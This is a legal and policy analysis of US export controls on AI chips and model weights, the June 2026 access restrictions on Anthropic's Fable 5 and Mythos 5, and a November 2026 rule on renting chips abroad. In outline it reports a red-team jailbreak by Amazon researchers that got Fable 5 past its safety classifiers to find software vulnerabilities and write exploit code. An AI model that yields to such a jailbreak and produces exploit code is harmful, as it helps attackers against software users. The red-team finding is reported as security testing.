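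In May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. In August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip from such a factory if Huawei took part in the transaction, even as an indirect buyer. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and ended deliveries in September.

In October 2022 BIS added two more rules, one for advanced computing items and one for supercomputers, aimed at China as a whole. In December 2024 it extended the method to chipmaking machines, including foreign machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology. A Japanese machine can therefore be subject to US law because of a processor in its control panel.

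These claims go further than those of 1982, yet no allied government has ordered a chip company to ignore them. One reason is that the allies share more of the US goal. Western European governments wanted Siberian gas, whereas by 2020 several were restricting Huawei's equipment in their own mobile networks. BIS also justified the chip rules by citing China's military programmes, which answers the European Community's complaint that the United States had not claimed the pipeline rules protected national security.

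Washington also left some controls to allied governments. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own export controls in 2023 after negotiations with the United States, so a Dutch manufacturer that refuses a Chinese order is often obeying Dutch law. BIS exempted both countries from most of the December 2024 extension.

Dependence on American suppliers may be the most important difference. Once John Brown had its rotors, it could finish and ship a turbine, but a modern chip factory continually needs American spare parts, software updates and service engineers. If Taiwan had ordered TSMC to keep supplying Huawei, the order could not have replaced those parts, updates or engineers, and TSMC would have risked its business with every other customer.

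The European Union has a legal tool for resisting such rules, a 1996 blocking law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American measures against Cuba and Iran, but it has never added the chip rules to the law's list. China has also adopted a blocking decree, but has much less influence over a factory in Taiwan than Taiwan's government does.

### The first control on model weights

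In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same method to AI model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first American export control on model weights. The rule also required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with broad exceptions for allies.

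The US control list gives each type of item a code, and the new code for weights was 4E091. It covered a model's "parameters", meaning every value the model learns during training, if training the model had used at least 10^26 computing operations. About 25,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take almost four months to do this. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, but not collecting and preparing the data.

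BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability because researchers had found that models trained with more computation generally perform better. It chose 10^26 operations because developers already stored smaller models in many countries, so controlling those would have had little effect. It acknowledged that better measures might appear.

Licence applications for most of the world faced a presumption of denial, because one leaked copy of the weights could spread without limit. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could mostly receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. These companies could also store the weights in other countries, except Macau and those under a US arms embargo. The rule put no new limits on people abroad using hosted models.

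4E091 did not cover published weights. Under the EAR, software or technology generally counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An American developer could therefore post a model online for anyone to download, including people in China, but would have needed a licence to send the same weights to a company in Brazil without publishing them. Mondaq noted that whether an "open" model qualified depended on its terms of use. The general exclusion for published material predates 4E091 and is still in force.

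BIS said it excluded open models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. According to the rule's preamble, the exclusion also allowed a company to retrain a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations and keep the result private without a licence.

Another exclusion meant that closed models less capable than the best open model did not need a licence, since there would be no reason to steal them. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed one. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

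### A transfer inside China

The rule also covered weights that foreigners trained abroad, through a new foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a kind of factory and its chips as major components. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on the advanced list, any weights above the threshold trained there were also subject to the EAR, wherever their owner wanted to send them.

Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gave the example of one Chinese company passing a model to another inside China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. The model is better than any published one. The company has kept the weights private but now wants to give a copy to a company in Shanghai.

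The model is above the threshold, and neither exclusion applies, so its weights fall under 4E091. The H800s are subject to the EAR because a Taiwanese factory made them with American technology, and the weights are subject to the EAR because those chips produced them. Giving the weights to a new user within China is an in-country transfer, and 4E091 required a licence for such transfers in every country. The exception for allies does not apply. The company in Hangzhou would therefore have needed a licence from BIS, which would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

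Retraining the model on Chinese chips would not have helped, because under the rule the weights stayed under American control even after further training on other equipment. Training it from the start on Huawei's Ascend chips might not have helped either, because the American guidance of May 2025 against advanced Chinese chips named some Ascend chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But the Shanghai company could have downloaded the weights freely if the Hangzhou company had published them. It could also have used the model over the internet, because the weights would not have been transferred.

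BIS had no obvious way to learn of the transfer, because no American took part in it and no customs officer would have seen it. If BIS had found out, it could have blacklisted both companies, but Chinese AI companies were already largely cut off from the most advanced American chips.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and a threat to American innovation, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

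The formal repeal took another eighteen months. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule on global access to AI chips in February 2026, then withdrew it in March without giving a reason (Freifeld 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and warned exporters that they might face some risk over past shipments because the government has five years to bring a case.

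On 19 November 2026, the rule on renting chips abroad formalised the rescission, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Holland & Knight reports that the rule removed both 4E091 and the direct product rule for weights. BIS therefore never enforced the claim over foreign weights against anyone, and no court or foreign government had to respond to an actual case.

### Can a file be American?

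The Community's 1982 objection applies even more strongly to weights than to turbines. A turbine built to an American design at least contains American engineering. In the Hangzhou example, Chinese engineers produced the weights from their data through many calculations on the chips, and the resulting file contains no part of those chips.

The United States could reply that the buyer of a chip accepts the conditions that come with it. That is a fair argument for conditions in a contract or export licence, at least against the person who agreed to them. But it does not apply to the Shanghai company, which bought nothing from an American supplier, and it does not explain how a 2025 rule could attach new conditions to chips Nvidia sold in 2023. Even where the buyer did agree, the Community's answer still applies, because China can object to an intrusion on its own jurisdiction whatever a Chinese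 company has signed.

A better reply is that the main penalty takes effect in the United States. When BIS blacklists a foreign company, it forbids people to supply that company with American goods, and a state is largely free to choose its trading partners, as the Nicaragua judgment confirmed. But this justifies the penalty, not the claim to make law for the foreign company. A ban on supplying the Hangzhou company does not make the company's transfer unlawful. If American law binds the company, however, the transfer is an offence, and its managers could face arrest on a visit to the United States or to a country that extradites suspects there.

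National security is a stronger ground now than it was in 1982. BIS argued that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model could use its abilities permanently, perhaps including for help with biological or chemical weapons. If a transfer were likely to give a weapons programme such a model, many states might accept an American claim. But the Community described the protective ground as covering acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, and selling a commercial model is not one of them. The threshold of 10^26 operations measured the size of the training run, so it would have covered a harmless translation model as well as a model that was dangerous.

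Another problem is that other states could make the same claim. Making the most advanced AI chips requires the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If the origin of a tool gives a state authority over everything made with it, the Netherlands could require a licence when one company in California passes weights to another, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

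For chips, there is some evidence that customary law is moving towards the American claim. Companies in allied countries comply with the direct product rules, and in October 2025 China announced a similar claim over foreign goods made with its rare earths. But compliance is weak evidence of legal acceptance when companies would lose their suppliers if they refused. For weights, there is no such practice, because the United States gave up its claim before anyone had to comply with it.

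## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

The United States never enforced its 2025 control on model weights, but in June 2026 it restricted the use of two models over the internet. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, to stop giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it got a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, within hours. The restrictions lasted eighteen days, and the government never published them in the Federal Register.

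### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that might help a cyberattack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

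Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past the classifiers. With the right prompt, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the jailbreak, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June.

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" included Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no end date for the requirement. Anthropic complied but objected the same evening, in its *Statement on the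 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. According to National Law Review, one stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025, and the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. These letters usually concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

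### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) reported that the list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

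The end of the licence requirement did not restore access to both models for everyone:

| Date | Who needed a licence | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nobody | The public, worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic, for any foreigner's access to either model | None | None |
| 26 June | Anthropic, except for Mythos 5 and the listed organisations | None | About 100 US companies and agencies |
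| 30 June | Nobody | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Nobody | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

From July, a bank in Frankfurt could use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, even though US export rules no longer required a licence for either. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners. National Law Review reported that in the second half of July only approved US institutions had access to the model. The foreign partners were waiting on an understanding between Anthropic and the US government that they could not read or challenge.

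### Two grounds for one letter

Lutnick cited two provisions. One was Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The section lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

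Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will go to a "military-intelligence" user, or be put to a "military-intelligence" use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen with Anthropic's models.

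Neither provision fits the whole order. Section 744.22(b) allows a private letter with immediate effect, but it addresses risks from the intelligence services of a few governments, and Lutnick used it to cut off Canadians. He could argue that spies hide their nationality, so a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would stop only those who were honest about theirs. That is a fair point about an online service open to anyone with a payment card, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product that an intelligence service might want.

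Section 4817 is better suited to a broad control on a new technology, but it appears to require a specific procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If it had not, they asked on what basis it claimed to bypass that process. They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence use, which the letter to Anthropic did not specify.

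### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions allowed Lutnick to restrict only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. So his order depended on treating a user's access to a hosted model as one of these, which BIS had not done before.

When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, only the question and the answer cross the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that customers who use software on a provider's server do not receive an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, noted that the opinions were still on BIS's website after the June order. It also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House in January 2026 that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though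 legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The government might have argued that each foreign user received a "release" of the model, just as a foreign engineer receives one under the deemed export rule by reading controlled designs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily give a person the technology, and that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users never see the weights or the source code.

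Distillation gives the government a better argument. A rival developer can send a model a massive number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so some of the ability crosses the border even though the weights do not. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to the EAR's deemed export rule, which excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so it would more easily justify limiting bulk use by suspicious accounts than banning a single question from a foreign student.

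In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers a narrower theory. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a particular answer might count if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Rozenshtein argues that to defend a ban on all foreign access on this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

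Treating an AI model as a controlled item was also new. Mayer Brown observed that earlier controls had dealt with weights or source code, and that Lutnick had not identified the controlled goods or software that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. This is probably the smaller difficulty, because the EAR cover nearly everything inside the United States, including unpublished files, which gives BIS a good claim to authority over the weights. BIS has a much weaker case for treating the weights as delivered to a customer who never receives them.

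### What a control on weights would have missed

A control limited to the weights would have affected almost no users. As Rozenshtein points out, it would have affected mainly the foreign employees who work with the weights, including some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The 2025 control on weights likewise did not affect users of hosted models.

Lutnick's restriction on access covered Fable's public users and the companies that had built products on the model. It also gave him a remedy that a control on weights cannot provide, because a developer can end or restore hosted access in an evening. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a wider shift from controlling objects, such as weights and chips, to controlling who may use a capability and for what. Developers then have to do much of the enforcement, because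 only they can see who the users are.

Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and faced prosecution for mistakes. Online services routinely block countries by network address, so an order against only users located abroad might have left most Americans connected. But Lutnick's order applied by nationality as well as location, so a French student in Boston was a foreign person while an American in Paris was not. A network address shows roughly where a computer is, and a payment card shows who pays, but neither shows citizenship or permanent residence. A business account may also serve employees of many nationalities.

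Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute. Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether access is an export.

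### The government's defence

Officials defended the order mainly on factual grounds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he said made a cyberweapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused.

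Anthropic described the same jailbreak as minor. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

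In July the BIS under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Members had read reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told them, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. There was no interagency review. Kessler said none was necessary because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters.

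That may well be right for section 744.22(b), and there is a practical case for it, since a review could take longer than an attack. But it does not answer the House members' question about the process for identifying a new technology under section 4817. Urgency also does not explain why the government published no reasons in the following eighteen days.

### The allies and the switch

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the shutdown. At a lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned of the consequences if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies, National Law Review reported.

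Some European lawmakers were blunter, calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and saying that the European Union needed its own AI. The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that losing the models had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

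*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes this kind of power. It argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state gains power over other states if it has legal authority over a hub and institutions able to use that authority. It can collect information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). A standard example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

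*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal scholar's article published in Just Security after Trump's June executive order on AI, applies the chokepoint effect to the administration's wider way of governing. It argues that the administration uses control over chokepoints to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The order to Anthropic closely fits Farrell and Newman's conditions, because Anthropic was an American company with customers almost everywhere and a single official could restrict it by letter.

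But Fable was a poor chokepoint. SWIFT can identify each bank's country, so it could cut off Iran and keep serving everyone else. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the US government could not deny Fable to other countries without also denying it to Americans. Users could also replace Fable more easily than a bank can replace SWIFT. A programmer in Lyon could switch to another company's model the same evening and keep working, with some loss of quality.

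These weaknesses may not last. If developers begin to verify their users' nationality, perhaps to avoid another total shutdown, the government could cut off one country at a time with little effect on Americans. The gap between the best model and its substitutes could also widen. Meanwhile, the settlement expanded what the US government can see. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it has agreed to report malicious activity to the government and to share its threat intelligence with the government before publishing it. Some of those reports will concern people in allied countries.

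### Did the allies have a claim?

The allies had little basis in international law for objecting. European governments protested in 1982 because Washington was giving orders to companies in Europe, whereas the June 2026 order was given to an American company and concerned a service that the company ran. Territory and nationality, the two least disputed grounds of jurisdiction, both supported the order. It also formally applied to re-exports between foreign countries, but foreign customers had never received the weights and so had none to re-export.

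The principle of non-intervention did not help much either. Lutnick asked nothing of any foreign government, so he was not using the shutdown to force a policy change, and under the Nicaragua judgment a state may stop trade that it has not promised to continue. An ally also could not easily claim that it had lost the ability to choose, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available.

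Trade law offers a little more, in principle. The Commission's remark about discrimination echoes the WTO's rule of equal treatment, but the order treated all foreign countries alike and distinguished them only from the United States. The WTO's general ban on export restrictions covers goods, but a hosted model looks much more like a service. Washington would have invoked the security exception in any case.

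To have a firmer claim, a government would have needed a treaty or contract, signed before the shutdown, that promised continued access. Even a contract with Anthropic might not have helped, since companies rarely promise to keep supplying a service when their own government forbids it. The remaining remedies are practical and depend on how far a state can reduce its reliance on foreign companies.

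### What restrained Washington

Most of the visible pressure on the government came from inside the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions. Members of Congress from both parties demanded reasons for the restrictions. American businesses had also lost access to the models, and one was in court. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

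The sequence in which access returned supports the same conclusion. American companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 first, and foreign partners were still waiting after the licence requirement had ended. If Macron's warning had any effect, it was probably because of his point about the harm to American companies. Lutnick gave a different reason, that Anthropic had made significant progress and appropriate safeguards were in place. The public letters do not show how much each reason mattered.

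Competition also made it harder for Washington to keep a leading model off the market for long. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) judged that restrictions on American releases could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, so customers would soon have a strong model that Lutnick could not shut off by letter. This pressure depends on close substitutes, so it would be weakest for a model that can do something no other model can, which is the kind Washington most wants to control.

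### Licensing by request

The order to Anthropic also changed how American developers release models. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under it, the government would assess a model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. If the model qualified, the developer would give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The executive order gave no criteria for choosing the partners and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

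OpenAI was the next to release a major model. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the public got access on 9 July, several weeks before the voluntary framework was final, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026).

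The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The White House disputes this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes an official who told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, but it also describes the administration as deciding who received early access.

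Kessler's testimony supports the critics. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer facing that prospect is not choosing freely, even if no rule requires it to take part. An ordinary licensing system would at least give it published criteria and a decision it could appeal.

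The administration finished the framework at the end of July but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies may know the details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that developers may submit closed models for review and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. The framework therefore leaves out much of the Chinese competition.

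Protect Democracy, an American non-profit organisation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text and any record of its legal basis. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The public has also lost a source of information about the tests, because the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

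As of December 2026, GPT-5.6 has been on general release for five months and the framework is still unpublished. The terms that matter most to other governments may be those on access before release. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before June, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that joins the framework may still show an unreleased model to a foreign government, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

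## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

In November 2026 the Commerce Department published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", a rule that took effect on 19 November. It can require a US licence when a data centre outside the United States rents AI chips to Chinese companies, even if no American owns, runs or uses the data centre. The department had made a similar claim in June, when it treated the use of a hosted model as an export, but it did not publish a rule then.

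BIS (2026) said the rule would keep restricted buyers from renting chips in third countries to get around the limits on sales. Its announcement also described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

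### What 12 million TPP buys

The main control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), concerns data centres that give companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to such a data centre.

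Dividing 12 million by the exact TPP of an Nvidia H100, 15,832, gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 crosses the threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
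| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, and it applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use at a site, however long ago the chips arrived, rather than to a buyer's yearly shipments.

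A Chinese company could still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 750 H100s. But a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the repealed control on weights applied, would take those chips more than ten years at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

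An H100 server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold corresponds to about one megawatt of servers. Power use also allows a very rough comparison between renting and smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those were all H100s, their servers would draw about 175 megawatts. Data centres in Malaysia alone have about 700 megawatts serving the Chinese market. Much of that is ordinary cloud computing, but if a quarter of it were H100 servers, Chinese customers would have as much AI computing power there as smugglers delivered in all of 2024.

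### Who counts as a Chinese customer

As WilmerHale describes it, the threshold applies to all the covered companies at a site combined, so two Shanghai companies that rent 400 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit.

BIS also counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads so that they work as one, even if their only connection is digital. An operator could stay below the threshold by putting 700 H100s in each of several unconnected sites, but its customer would then struggle to use them together for one large training run.

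A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company is registered. BIS already applied this test to chip sales. Mondaq (2026) reports that in May BIS issued guidance confirming that its licence requirement covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Suppliers must now also ask about "direct or indirect ownership or control", which is meant to catch spin-offs and restructured companies. In 1982 the European Community objected when Washington treated French companies as American because of their parents. That objection has less force here, because the parent's nationality determines whom a data centre may serve without a licence, not who must obey American law.

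The test can also cover a customer with no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the control to a customer that trains a model for a Chinese company or provides a model to one. So if a start-up in Tokyo rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and licenses the resulting model to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre may need a licence.

A supplier is liable only if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which under the EAR includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. BIS also expects a supplier to obtain details of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

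The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides "exclusively" for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video platform can therefore keep renting chips in Johor to choose the next clip for its viewers. The exemption does not cover a system that writes text or makes videos, or a cluster used for both recommending and generating content. BIS will find it hard to check from outside what a cluster is used for, because the same chips can do either job and a tenant can change the program in minutes.

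### A transfer without movement

BIS applies Section 744.24 to chips that are already in place as well as to chips leaving places such as California or Taiwan, which makes it broader than an ordinary export control. As WilmerHale quotes the rule, a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as an in-country transfer.

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 B200s for its data centre in Johor before November 2026 and rents some of them to a Japanese carmaker. The carmaker leaves, and in January 2027 the company offers 400 of the chips to a customer from Shanghai. Those 400 chips have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, which is above the threshold. The new rental changes the use of the chips, and BIS classes that change as a transfer within Malaysia. The company therefore needs a US licence to sign the rental contract, even though it owns the chips and they stay in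 Malaysia. With 300 chips, or 10.8 million TPP, it would not need one under this section.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control applies to whoever possesses the chips, including someone who was not a party to the original sale. For new sales, suppliers must warn recipients that a later change of use may require a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The United States can then at least argue that these buyers knew the terms, but it cannot argue this about buyers who installed their chips before the rule existed.

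BIS treats existing services differently. A data centre that provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant", though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

The control does not cover chips inside the United States because, as the National Law Review points out, they have never been exported. Section 744.24 therefore does not apply to anyone when a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia, but the same rental at an American company's data centre in Johor would need a licence. This difference weakens any claim that the rentals are dangerous in themselves. However, US authorities can search a data centre in Virginia and order its operator to cut off a tenant, which they cannot do in Johor.

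### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It decides case by case, based partly on how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS, according to the National Law Review (2026). A government that helps BIS can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips.

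Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided their suppliers report each month on the parties, the quantity and the destination. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes two sets of conditions in Singapore, one for Amazon, Microsoft and Google and a stricter one for everyone else. The exemption has a security reason, because Washington can investigate and punish American companies more easily, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors. It doesn't cover section 744.24, so an American company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers there.

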